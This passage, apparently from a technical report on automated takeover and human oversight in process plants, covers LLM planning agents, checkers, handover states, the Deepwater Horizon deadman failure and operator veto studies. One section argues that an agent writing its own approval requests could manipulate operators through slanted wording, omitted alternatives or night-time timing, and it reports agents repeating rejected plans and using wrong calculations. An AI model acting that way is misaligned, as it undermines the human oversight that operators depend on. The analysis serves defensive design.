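*OperAItor*, the simulated chemical plant from the detection examples above, allows a direct comparison of checking methods. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios, some with two or three faults at once. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With their plans checked, three of the four models cut the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered 52% to 66% of the loss.

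The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, was the weakest, and for it the choice of checker made a large difference:

| Arrangement | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| Agent, no check on its plans | 13 |
| Agent, with an LLM as judge | 15 |
| Agent, with fixed rules | 7 |

The judge apparently made results slightly worse, though a difference of two stops could be due to chance. An LLM judge may make the same mistakes as the planner, just as two detectors can rely on the same faulty sensor. Fixed rules are less likely to repeat those mistakes because engineers write them from the plant's own documents.

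Some of the remaining stops were probably unavoidable. In four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have kept the plant running. A good agent should recognise such a case early enough for an orderly stop.

All the models in these studies are small or well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so a newer model might do better. But a better planner would not remove the checker's limits, which come from the information that engineers put into it.

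### Response time and the time available

The 25-minute wait at the tank leaves plenty of time for an agent that needs less than a minute to plan. If the agent started as soon as the system confirmed the fault, the operator would have more than 20 minutes to consider the result. Ten runs in a row at the reactor's 52-second average would take less than nine minutes.

But a plant keeps changing while the model works. Vyas and Mercangöz also had LLMs control two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Each setting was meant to cover the next 30 seconds. On the real heaters, the agent took an average of 34 seconds to choose a setting, and up to 73. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures no longer matched those in the prompt. Vyas and Mercangöz say this led to more retries, which lengthened the delays.

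In a simulated version that paused until the model finished, the average was only 12 seconds. An owner should therefore ask whether the simulator kept running while the supplier measured the response time.

The LLM was also a worse controller than conventional software. On the real heaters, the average temperature error with GPT-3.5 was 35% larger than with a conventional controller, and in the simulation it was nearly three times as large. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that conventional control remains best where time is tight, and suggest that LLMs could first be used to advise operators.

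If the agent runs on a cloud-based model, a terminal that loses its connection may lose the operator and the agent at the same time. Running the model on site avoids this but usually means using a smaller one, and the small local model did badly at planning routes. The default action therefore needs to work without the agent.

### Why a plan can pass the check and still fail

An LLM is meant to handle faults that nobody listed in advance. But as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, a digital twin can simulate a fault only if someone has modelled it. If the fault is entirely new, the twin tests the recovery plan on a simulated plant that behaves differently from the real one.

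Suppose the agent proposes diverting the fuel to a second tank of the same size, with 60 cm of room. The twin predicts that the level there will rise by 2 cm a minute and the tank will fill in 30 minutes, which is enough time for a technician who is 25 minutes away. But if a second delivery has started by mistake and the level actually rises by 3 cm a minute, the tank will fill in 20 minutes and overflow before the technician arrives, even though the twin correctly simulated the fault it was given.

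Even when the fault is known, the twin may have the wrong valve speeds, pipe resistances or sensor errors. *OperAItor* used a twin that matched the simulated plant exactly, so that differences between the models would not affect the comparison of checkers. The results therefore probably overstate how well a twin would work at a real site, where equipment wears and people make changes without updating the model.

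Rules have a similar limit. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed scheme for them in *ADMITBench*. A plan has to pass five tests:

- The record of the plan is complete.
- The evidence is valid and up to date.
- The plan addresses the hazard.
- The procedures and the agent's level of authority permit the action.
- The predicted consequences are acceptable.

The scheme rejects a plan that fails any one of them, however well it does on the others. This catches cases where the agent diagnoses the fault correctly but proposes an action it has no authority to take. The scheme also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor.

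The checker always gives the same record the same verdict, so if its plant information is flawed, for example because the site's procedures are incomplete, it will repeat the same error every time. Misra and colleagues stress that passing these tests does not certify a plant as safe or authorise anyone to use the agent there. They have published the method and two example plant profiles, but no results for any model.

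The checker can therefore guarantee only that a plan satisfies the rules and works in the model. How much this protects the real plant depends on how closely the rules and the model match it, and a mismatch is most likely when the fault is unlisted.

### AI in working plants

Several AI agents already control equipment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but they directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas rather than planning recovery, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which control moves earn the best score.

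Yokogawa, which built the system, trained the agents on a simulator and then introduced them in three phases. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions would still apply. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system when they announced it in October 2025.

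*Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in electricity. These company figures measure efficiency, so they are little evidence of how the agents would respond to a rare fault. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that Yokogawa's definition of autonomous control AI includes coping "to a certain extent" with situations it has not met before, but a definition doesn't show that the agents can do this.

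Fadhili shows that a large company will let trained software run part of a plant within existing safety limits. The LLM experiments have not yet reached that stage, since their only physical equipment was the pair of laboratory heaters.

Honeywell, another supplier of control systems, has an assistant that only advises the operator. The assistant cannot carry out a bad plan by moving the valves itself but, like a system that requires approval, it cannot protect a terminal that is unstaffed at night.

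### When the agent writes its own approval request

A cautious owner might keep the planning agent but require a person to approve its plans. The agent could then influence that person's decision, because it would write both the plan and the approval request and might also choose when to send it. A conventional timed takeover avoids this problem because engineers write its message and set its timing long before the fault.

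The wording of the agent's request could influence whether the operator approves it. Suppose the backup valve at the tank has failed, and the agent proposes to divert the fuel to a tank that holds a different grade. It could write, "Overflow in 30 minutes. Approve transfer to tank 5?" or "Approve mixing two fuels in tank 5? Stopping the supplier's pump would avoid this." Both messages are accurate, but a tired operator is more likely to approve the first.

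The first message also leaves out an alternative. The omission could be unintentional, for example because the supplier's pump belongs to another company and isn't in the plant database. A checker that tests only the plan it receives would not detect that a better one was missing.

Timing matters most if silence counts as approval, because a request sent at 3:00 am is then more likely to go through than one sent at 10:00 am. If developers trained an agent to increase the share of its plans that go ahead, it might learn to send more of them at night. An ordinary delay could also make a plan more likely to go through. If the agent needs many retries and sends its plan at minute 24 of a 25-minute wait, the operator has one minute to object.

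The experiments described here asked nobody to approve a plan, so they could not test any of these effects. They did demonstrate some related problems:

| Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent adds unnecessary commands | Shown on the simulated mixing unit |
| The agent repeats a plan that the checker has rejected | Shown on the maps of operating states |
| The agent supports its proposal with a wrong calculation | Shown in the heater study |
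| A convincing explanation leads an operator to approve a bad plan | Argued |
| The request leaves out a better alternative | Argued |
| The agent sends requests when nobody can answer | Argued |

In one example from the heater study, the LLM set out an energy calculation step by step but left out the heat escaping into the room. In a 30-second comparison, the LLM's predicted temperature ended up 3.3 degrees too high. An operator could easily mistake such neat working for a proper check. These wrong calculations are the study's closest link to the work of Misra and colleagues, who warn that explanations can sound credible even when the proposed action is unsafe, and that a confident but wrong recommendation can add to people's tendency to trust automation too much. They did not test these claims and say that studies with real operators are needed.

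### Limiting the agent's influence

Some of the rules in *ADMITBench* would help here. The plant profile fixes how far ahead the checker must look, so the agent cannot hide a delayed harm by choosing a shorter period. The agent also can't gain more authority by claiming to need it, and the checker trusts a reading based on its source, regardless of what the agent says about it.

Owners could treat the approval request in the same way. Fixed software would fill in the level, the time to overflow and the known drawbacks of each action, and always list the standard alternatives, including those the agent had not proposed. The clock would start at the sensor reading, as in any timed takeover. A plan that arrived too late for a proper review would lapse.

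If nobody responds when the agent asks for approval of a new plan, the system should take the default action that engineers have already tested. The agent could still help at night by choosing among several tested actions, such as closing the backup valve, stopping the delivery pump or slowing the flow.

Under this restriction, if every tested action fails and nobody answers, the tank may overflow while a workable plan waits for approval. If diverting the fuel without need would spoil $300,000 worth of it and an overflow would cost $2 million, then under the threshold rule described earlier, the system should carry out the plan when the fault is more than about 13% likely to be real. That calculation assumes the plan works and can lose no more than $300,000. But nobody knows the worst outcome of a plan that no engineer has reviewed, which could, for example, send fuel into the second tank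 while it is open for maintenance with someone inside.

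## Taking control, handing it back and testing the sequence

Whatever the default action is, the system eventually stops waiting and starts to move equipment, and later it has to hand control back. If the operator's understanding of who is in control doesn't match the system's state at either point, one may undo what the other has done. The specification therefore has to define every state of the takeover and which commands work in each.

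### The seven states

The table shows one possible sequence for the invented tank with the 25-minute wait. Times are minutes after the level reaches the alarm.

| State | What starts it | What the operator sees | Commands that work | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Somebody has accepted control | Level, valve positions, "takeover armed" | All | Routine readings |
| Alarm | Level reaches the alarm limit (minute 0) | The evidence and the time to overflow | All | Readings, and whom it alerted |
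| Countdown | A second detector confirms the fault (minute 2) | Time left and the action to come | All, plus veto and one acknowledgement | Each command, its sender and when it reached the terminal |
| Committed | The wait ends (minute 27) | "Closing backup valve, too late to veto" | Emergency stop at the valve | A saved copy of recent readings and settings |
| Acting | The terminal sends the command, seconds later | The valve's position as it moves | Emergency stop at the valve, and closing other valves | Valve position and level |
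| Holding | The valve confirms that it is shut (minute 30) | "System is holding the valve shut" | All except opening that valve | Level, and any attempt to open the valve |
| Handback | A person asks for control | A summary of events and remaining faults | Accept or decline | Who accepted, and what they had checked |

The single acknowledgement moves the end of the wait from minute 27 to minute 32. The valve is then shut by minute 35, five minutes before the level would reach the safety trip.

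Each state also needs a way out if the expected event doesn't happen. If the valve's three minutes pass without confirmation that it is shut, the system should report the failure and try the next action, such as stopping the delivery pump.

The committed state lasts a few seconds. In that time the terminal saves the evidence, checks that nobody has already closed the valve, and decides whether to accept a veto that arrives close to the end of the wait. If the link has a four-second delay, a veto that the operator sends two seconds before the deadline arrives two seconds after it. The terminal should use its own clock to decide whether the veto arrived in time, and the operator's screen should show the veto as "sent" until the terminal replies that it has accepted or refused it.

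Seven states are a lot for a tired operator to follow. De Winter and colleagues describe mode errors, in which a person does something that suits one mode while the machine is in another. These errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and can switch between them by itself, as it does in a timed takeover. The log should record all seven states, but the screen could reduce them to four messages, always shown in the same place: "watching", "will act at 3:27", "acting" and "holding".

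### Late vetoes and opposing commands

Suppose a veto arrives when the backup valve is half shut. Stopping the valve there would leave fuel flowing into the tank at a reduced but unknown rate, and reopening it would bring back the original danger. The system should finish closing the valve and tell the operator how to ask for it to be reopened.

Other actions should stop even if the veto comes late. If the system is diverting fuel into a tank that holds another grade, every further minute spoils more fuel, so the transfer should stop as long as something else can keep the level in the original tank from rising. A robot holding a handle should let go and back away. Designers have to decide for each action when finishing becomes safer than stopping. The emergency stop at the equipment should work at any point, because the person pressing it may have a hand in the machinery.

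Two people can also give opposite commands. If the operator orders the valve shut and a supervisor at another screen orders it open, a system that always follows the latest command could move the valve back and forth. Only one named person should control the tank at a time, and anyone else should have to ask for control before opening a valve. Any authorised person should still be able to close one, because closing is clearly the safe direction at the tank. Both screens should show the conflict and the names, so that the two people can phone each other. For a valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor, neither opening nor closing is always safe, so the designers have to decide in advance whose command takes priority.

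### A link that comes back halfway

After a communication failure, the control room may receive readings from the terminal again while its commands still fail to reach the terminal. The screen then looks normal, so the operator may believe that a veto has gone through.

OPC UA Safety, a set of rules for sending safety data between controllers, covers this kind of failure. It is now part of the IEC's international standard *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025). According to the OPC Foundation's *6.3.4 SafetyConsumer interfaces*, a receiving controller replaces the incoming readings with fail-safe values when it detects too many errors, which can mean two errors less than 6, 60 or 600 minutes apart, depending on the setting.

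The substitute values are all zeros, which is dangerous for a tank because a reading of zero looks like an empty tank. Under the rules, designers supply their own constants where zero is unsuitable. For the tank, the software should show the level as unknown and treat it as high.

Each direction of a two-way link has its own receiver, and a person has to confirm that normal values may return. The OPC Foundation's *B.3 Use cases for Operator Acknowledgment* describes three ways to do this. People can confirm each direction separately, one person at a fixed end can restore both directions, or a person at either end can restore both. The second is the most practical for an unstaffed terminal, with someone in the control room confirming. The third would let a visiting technician restore the link without the operator knowing. With any of them, the screen should not offer a veto until a test message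 has gone to the terminal and back.

The countdown has to continue while the link is down, and old commands should expire. If a veto sent at minute 10 arrives at minute 25, the level has risen 30 cm since the operator made that decision. The terminal should reject the veto, show the current level and prompt the operator again.

### A restart of the timer

The controller that runs the countdown may itself lose power or freeze. If it restarts at minute 15 and begins the 25-minute wait again, the wait ends at minute 40, just as the level reaches the safety trip. A second restart at minute 30 would move the end to minute 55, five minutes after the overflow.

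The controller should store the deadline as a time of day, in memory that survives a power cut, and read it back when it restarts. If the deadline has passed or the stored value is damaged, and the level is still above the alarm, the controller should close the valve at once. If the clock resets to an earlier year, the deadline will seem years away, so the system can also use the level as a check. Rising at 2 cm a minute, the level is 54 cm above the alarm at minute 27, and the system can act at that height whatever the clock shows. If an acknowledgement has extended the wait, it can act at 64 cm instead.

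Some safety functions start up blocked and stay blocked until they receive a new reset signal. *Details about the signal sequence diagram*, from the documentation for the controller programming tool PLCnext Engineer, shows an example. This prevents an unexpected start in a machine that is safe when switched off. The tank site is unattended, so a block that only a person could remove would disable the takeover. The block should apply to restarting the delivery and leave the takeover armed.

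### Handing control back

Once the backup valve is shut and the level is steady, the system should not return to normal by itself. The inlet valve is still stuck, so reopening the backup valve could start the tank filling again. Somebody has to check whether the fault has cleared, because the sensors show only that the immediate danger has stopped.

The acknowledgement rule in OPC UA Safety is a useful model, although it governs a data link and not a valve. The receiving controller asks for an acknowledgement only when three conditions hold:

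1. It has switched to substitute values because there were too many errors.
2. There are no errors now.
3. Nobody has acknowledged yet.

It then waits for a signal to change from 0 to 1 and ignores any change that came before the request. An operator therefore cannot approve the return in advance, and a jammed button has no effect. The OPC Foundation expects the signal to come from a person responsible for checking the installation.

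The one exception to the rule is that designers can let normal values return without a person stepping in if messages were only late or missing and an automatic restart is safe. Corrupted data always requires a person. The tank could work the same way, so that a brief loss of the link clears by itself but a takeover does not. The OPC Foundation's *9.5 Safety manual* treats frequent requests as a sign that somebody needs to check the installation, for example for electrical interference.

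According to the PLCnext Engineer documentation, ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, has a similar rule for manual resets. The reset must not cause any action by itself, and the person making it must have an unobstructed view of the area. At the tank, accepting control should therefore leave the backup valve shut, and opening the valve should take a second command. A distant operator cannot see the area directly and has to rely on a technician or a camera.

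In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design proposal for air traffic control, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out that someone who takes over under stress also has to understand both the situation and how the automation handled it. This may take longer than doing the whole job without automation. They propose presenting information at the level at which the person works, and when the person can use it. They developed the idea on a single scripted scenario, which does not show that operators perform better with it.

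For the tank, an invented summary at that level might read: "Nobody answered by 3:27, so the system closed the backup valve. It was shut at 3:30. The level is steady at 41 cm below overflow. There is still no confirmation that the inlet valve is closed. A technician arrives at 4:10." A list of 200 time-stamped events would contain the same facts, but the operator would have to find them.

A click on "accept" does not show that anyone has read the summary, so the system could ask the technician to enter something that only a check would reveal, such as the observed position of the inlet valve. If the answer doesn't match the sensor readings, the backup valve stays shut.

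### Deepwater Horizon's deadman function

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to temporarily abandon the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Staff of BP, which ran the project, and Transocean, which owned the rig, had misread a test and believed cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The explosion and fire that followed killed 11 people and injured 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why the last barrier, the blowout preventer, did not seal the well.

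A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on the seabed, with the drill pipe running through it. Some of its parts close around the pipe. Another, the blind shear ram, has blades that cut the pipe and then seal the well. The crew could operate these from the rig, and a "deadman" function could close the shear ram by itself. The crew had to arm it, and it then waited until three things had happened:

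- The rig's electrical power and signals had stopped.
- The preventer's two control units, the blue and yellow pods, had lost contact with each other.
- The hydraulic pressure from the rig had gone.

Requiring all three conditions made it unlikely that one broken cable would cause the system to cut an intact pipe. The system had no countdown or veto, because anyone who wanted to object would have had to do so through the same broken cables.

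A simulation suggests that oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8:51 pm. The driller noticed an odd pressure difference at 9:31. At about 9:43 the crew closed a rubber seal around the pipe, but it leaked, probably because the flow had eroded it. At about 9:47 they most likely closed a pipe ram, a stronger seal, which stopped the flow from the well. But oil and gas already above the blowout preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came at about 9:49. A few minutes later a crew member pressed the button that should have cut the pipe and released the rig, but there was no sign that it worked.

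The explosion had probably met all three deadman conditions. Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to close the shear ram. Both pods had hidden faults:

| Pod | Wiring fault | Battery fault | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Missing or disconnected wires signalled, wrongly, that the rig's power and signals had failed | The pod ran on its 27-volt battery until it was flat, before the day of the accident | Could not operate any valve |
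| Yellow | Two coils that should have opened a control valve together worked against each other | A 9-volt battery failed, so one coil received no command | The other coil opened the valve, and the ram started to close |

One fault in the yellow pod cancelled the effect of the other. If both 9-volt batteries had been working, the control valve would probably have stayed shut and the ram would not have moved.

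The U.S. Chemical Safety Board based this account on tests of the recovered equipment and a similar valve, and calls it the most likely explanation. Other investigators had thought that the ram might not have closed until 22 April, when an underwater vehicle triggered a different function.

### Why cutting the pipe did not seal the well

The shear ram could cut a pipe only if the pipe was near the centre of the preventer. On 20 April the pipe had buckled to one side, so the blades cut only part of it. The rest jammed between the flat parts of the ram and kept the ram from closing fully.

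The board attributes the buckling to an effect called effective compression. No pipe is perfectly straight, and where it curves slightly, the wall is longer on the outside of the bend than on the inside. Pressure inside the pipe therefore acts on a larger area on the outer side and pushes the bend outwards. If the pressure outside the pipe is much lower, this push can overcome the pipe's stiffness and buckle it. When the crew closed the pipe ram, pressure built up inside the pipe while it was falling outside the pipe above the ram.

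The crew's action at 9:47 was correct, but it probably also moved the pipe to where the automatic action could not work. The partial cut then punctured the pipe and restarted the flow that the pipe ram had stopped minutes earlier. Here the half-finished action was worse than none, which is the strongest argument for deciding in advance what happens if an action stops halfway.

### Why nobody had found the faults

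A fault in a deadman function has no effect until the function is needed, so it can go unnoticed for longer than a fault in equipment that runs every day, which soon disturbs the process. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator warned of this problem and found that diagnostics for such systems were "essentially nonexistent".

The crew tested the preventer's ordinary functions every week, but these tests could use a low-pressure command to close the shear ram. Closing it in an emergency required a high-pressure command, which went through the miswired valve in the yellow pod. No US rule or industry guideline at the time required a test of the deadman function. Transocean's instructions for rebuilding such valves included a test with both coils on. The miswired valve would have opened with either coil alone, but it would have failed this test. Investigators found no record that anyone had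 done the test.

Redundancy can hide faults too. Suppose each of four computers has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of having failed unnoticed, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one has failed is 59%, but a test of the whole system would pass 99.8% of the time because the system needs only one working computer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned in 2014 that the new industry test had this weakness, and that a blowout preventer with the Deepwater Horizon's wiring could have passed the test if its batteries were fresh.

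The manufacturer's factory test was better because it checked each of the four computers alone, in two ways:

1. Cut the power and signals and confirm that nothing happens for 30 seconds. Then cut the hydraulic pressure and confirm that the sequence starts within 15 seconds.
2. Repeat this in the opposite order.

The order matters because the blue pod already registered the rig's power and signals as lost. In the second test, it would have started the sequence as soon as hydraulic pressure was lost, before the tester had cut anything else.

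Better tests would have found the wiring and battery faults, but they would not have saved the well that night. The shear ram probably started to close, and it failed because the designers had not allowed for an off-centre pipe. For most of the drilling, the pipe was also too large for the ram's published cutting capacity. Designers and owners had made wrong assumptions about the conditions of use, and a test finds such errors only if it reproduces those conditions. This is difficult for a shear ram, because cutting a pipe can damage the blades. A tank's backup valve is easier to test properly, but the test has to close it against a full flow of fuel.

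### Injected faults and proof tests

One way to test a takeover is to create faults deliberately and see whether the sequence responds as its designers intended. Each test at the tank has an expected result:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Raise the liquid around the float switch | The system registers a high level |
| Cut the link at minute 10 | The terminal tries another route and the countdown continues |
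| Restart the controller at minute 15 | The wait still ends at minute 27 |
| Deliver one veto just before the wait ends, and another just after it | The terminal accepts the first and refuses the second |
| Order the valve open and shut from two screens | The valve shuts and both people see the conflict |
| Block the valve | The system reports the failure and tries the next action |

Testers should repeat the relevant tests with each sensor, controller and link working alone, then restore everything. OPC UA Safety includes a signal that marks data from a device in test mode, so that the receiver does not use that data to control a hazardous process. An alarm should sound if a device stays in test mode after the test, or the test could leave the tank unprotected.

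A test should introduce the fault as close to the process as possible. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, technicians checked a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod, although the manufacturer had recommended raising the liquid level. Their method did not reveal a defect in the float, and the alarm did not sound on the day of the explosion.

A proof test is a regular check meant to reveal hidden faults in equipment that normally stands idle. If faults appear at a rate of λ a year and a test every T years finds them all, the average chance that the equipment is dead when the plant needs it is roughly

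λT / 2

With an invented λ of 0.02, yearly tests give an average of about 1%, and tests every five years give about 5%. These figures assume that the test finds every fault. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, and these remain until the owner replaces the equipment after ten years, the average rises to about 1.9%. The missed faults alone contribute 1%, which monthly testing would not reduce, so the owner needs to improve the test before running it more often.

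### Unannounced drills

Testing the sequence should include the operator. The usual one-in-ten failure rate comes from drills in which supervisors told operators about the alarm. An unannounced drill is therefore needed to test whether anyone notices it. A supervisor could send a simulated high-level reading to the control room at 3:00 am while the real sensors continue to protect the tank. The operator passes only by choosing an action that would stop the flow in time, so acknowledging the alarm is not enough.

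If operators really failed 10% of the time, the chance of n drills in a row without a failure would be 0.9ⁿ. For 30 drills this is about 4%, so 30 clean drills are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 10%. The number needed rises quickly for stricter claims:

| Claim | Drills needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10%, with no failures | About 30 |
| Failure rate below 10%, with one failure | About 46 |
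| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures | About 300 |

At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years and 300 take 25 years, by which time most of the staff will have changed. A control room can therefore support a claim of one failure in ten, but hardly one in a hundred. Even the one-in-ten figure applies only to the group. With 12 operators, each takes part in only two or three of the 30 drills, too few to reveal one person who usually sleeps through the alarm.

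Drills can also make operators look more responsive than they are, because operators who expect one a month may watch more closely than usual. They may also mistake a real alarm for a drill, so they should treat every alarm as real until the supervisor ends the exercise. In some drills, the operator should be told not to respond, and the drill should continue through the handback, so that the system actually closes the valve and somebody has to take control from it.

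### Combining the two failure rates

Suppose the operator fails to stop the overflow with probability 0.1 and the automatic action fails with probability 0.01 (both figures are invented). Multiplying them gives 0.001, or one overflow in 1,000 faults, leaving aside the safety trip. This is valid only if the two failures are independent. They are not independent if the alarm and the takeover depend on the same level sensor, because one sensor failure would disable both.

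| Arrangement | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| One shared sensor that fails with probability 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011 |
| The same sensor, with an automatic action ten times as reliable | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.010 |
| Two sensors, either of which can start both the alarm and the takeover, with 5% of sensor failures shared | About 0.0016 |

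The shared sensor makes an overflow about 11 times as likely. A better valve then does almost nothing to prevent overflows, while a second sensor removes most of the added risk.

An owner could not confirm the 0.001 directly, because that would take about 3,000 tests without a joint failure. The owner has to estimate it from separate figures for the person and the equipment, and the available figures may cover only one of them. Under Norwegian offshore guidance, for example, a blowout preventer should fail in fewer than one in 100 attempts to seal a well around the pipe or with no pipe in it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that this figure excludes failures by the person who has to press the button.

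A single event may also cause both failures. A storm could keep the operator busy at four other terminals and cut the power to the backup valve at this one. If the automatic action fails in 5% of the cases where the operator has already failed, instead of 1%, the probability that both fail is 0.005, five times the original estimate. Separate drills and proof tests would miss this, so the owner has to look for it by running some drills with the terminal's main power off and the normal link disconnected.

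## Whether operators notice the countdown and can stop it

A drill with a simulated high level tests whether operators respond to a fault, but the veto is meant to stop the system when its default action is wrong, for instance because a technician is already working on the valve. To use the veto, an operator has to notice the countdown, recognise that the action is wrong and object in time. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly with pilots and simulated drones.

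### Thirty seconds to veto a drone strike

The experiment closest to a timed takeover is in Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people, a mix of students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones with a list of targets to destroy. Three people used each of four versions of the software. In the management-by-exception version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. In the other three versions, the operator gave the commands to arm and fire.

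The wrong actions in this experiment were strikes on cancelled targets. A message told the operator that a target had been cancelled, and the operator had to remember this when the drone was about to fire. The message was red and came with a sound, according to the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). Participants still destroyed a total of one cancelled target in the quiet session and seven in the busy one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quiet session and three in the busy one, so the error rates were roughly 4% and 19%.

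People using the manual and exception versions made more of these errors than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell see the errors under exception as possible automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's action without looking for evidence against it. But people using the manual version made the same mistake without any automatic firing to rely on, so both groups may have missed or forgotten the message.

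The exception version also had advantages. Its users scored highest and best understood what was happening at the time, probably because they had fewer commands to give. Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones waited for a person in all four versions, and found that most of the waiting (63% in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one) happened because the operator didn't realise a drone needed attention. This suggests that making a countdown's message harder to miss would help much more than making its veto button quicker to use.

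Ruff and colleagues had earlier compared approval with veto more directly, with one person controlling up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report that approval produced the best performance and awareness in the 2002 study, but that the 2004 study found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell's own results seem to contradict the 2002 study, since the version they consider closest to approval did worst when people were busy. However, that version suggested changes to the schedule but did not carry them out once the operator agreed, which put it at level 4 on the ten-level scale rather than level 5.

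These experiments therefore do not settle whether people catch more wrong actions when they have to approve each one. The drone operators were also busy and had 30 seconds, while the terminal operator has 25 minutes but may have had nothing to do for hours beforehand. The terminal operator is less likely to run out of time but more likely to be away from the screen.

### Approving an action without understanding it

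Approval has weaknesses too, even when experienced people give it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction included goals that could not both be met or because the aircraft's automation carried it out incorrectly.

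The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation continue, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor system feedback and the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. The experiment had no veto condition, so it cannot show whether approval is better or worse than a countdown.

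The result probably applies to a control room better than the drone results do, because the pilots were professionals using a familiar kind of equipment. Suppose the command that closes the tank's backup valve also stops a pump that serves the next tank. An operator who checks only whether the valve should close will approve the command or let the countdown run, without noticing that the pump will stop too. The message should therefore list everything the command will change.

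None of these experiments involved AI agents, but an agent's plan is more likely than a single valve command to contain something unexpected. For example, one language model added unnecessary pump and valve activations on the simulated mixing unit.

Two student experiments looked at a related question, whether the computer should reassign a task on its own or ask the person first. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested 40 novices on a simulated air traffic task. During automated periods, they performed better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it.

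In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), students controlled the water levels in two reservoirs while watching gauges that the computer could take over. When the computer took over by itself, the students more often pressed keys for a task it was already doing. In a second experiment, the computer signaled the student to make the switch, which reduced the proportion of these errors. This result supports the wording of the earlier alarm message for the tank, which asks the operator to close the backup valve before the system does.

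### Taking over when the automation fails

An operator who vetoes an action then has to deal with the fault. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this after different amounts of automation. Sixteen staff at Idaho National Laboratory ran a simulated chemical plant, controlling a total of seven levels, temperatures and concentrations. Only four had worked as process operators, but everyone trained until they could run the plant for ten minutes without a shutdown.

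Each person used four modes. In approval mode, the software proposed a remedy when a reading began to drift and waited for the person to confirm it. In adaptable mode, the person chose which parts of the plant to automate. The faults were automation failures and pumps losing flow without any message. The table gives the average time that readings spent out of range in the minute after each kind of event.

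| Mode | After a routine change | After a fault | Shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 s | 5.8 s | 0.06 |
| Approval | 6.7 s | 7.0 s | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 s | 11.9 s | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 s | 16.7 s | 0.13 |

More automation shortened the time out of range after routine changes but lengthened it after faults. Compared with manual control, full automation saved 7.0 seconds per routine change and added 10.9 seconds per fault, so it reduced the total time out of range as long as there were more than about 1.6 routine changes for every fault. Routine changes vastly outnumber faults in a real plant, so the plant's average performance will make automation look good even if its operators have become much worse at dealing with faults.

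Some of the extra time may be unrelated to attention, because people in automatic mode had to switch the failed pump to manual before adjusting it. The experiment also had no countdown. The operator at the tank is probably most like the people in automatic mode, since the level controller runs by itself until something goes wrong.

Participants rated their own performance about equally in all four modes. When questioned during pauses in the simulation about the previous three minutes, they scored 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic mode. Yet after a fault, readings stayed out of range almost three times as long in automatic mode. A reviewer who wants to know whether operators can step in should therefore time them, because their own impressions may not reveal a problem.

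### Whether the pattern holds for professionals

Le Blanc and colleagues see their result as an example of a trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues described, in which automation improves normal performance but makes failures harder to handle. Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of those 18 experiments used participants who were not students. They compare these four with an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. The operators' awareness of the situation improved as their procedures became more automated, the opposite of the predicted pattern. Three of the other four experiments also measured awareness, and in those it neither rose nor fell with automation.

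This is a good reason not to apply student results directly to a control room, but the table is weak evidence that the trade-off disappears among professionals. Only one of the five experiments measured how well people did their main task after returning to manual control. The method also counts any difference that is not statistically significant as zero. One of the five, the drone experiment, had three people per version, so even a large effect could easily be counted as zero.

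### Bainbridge's argument

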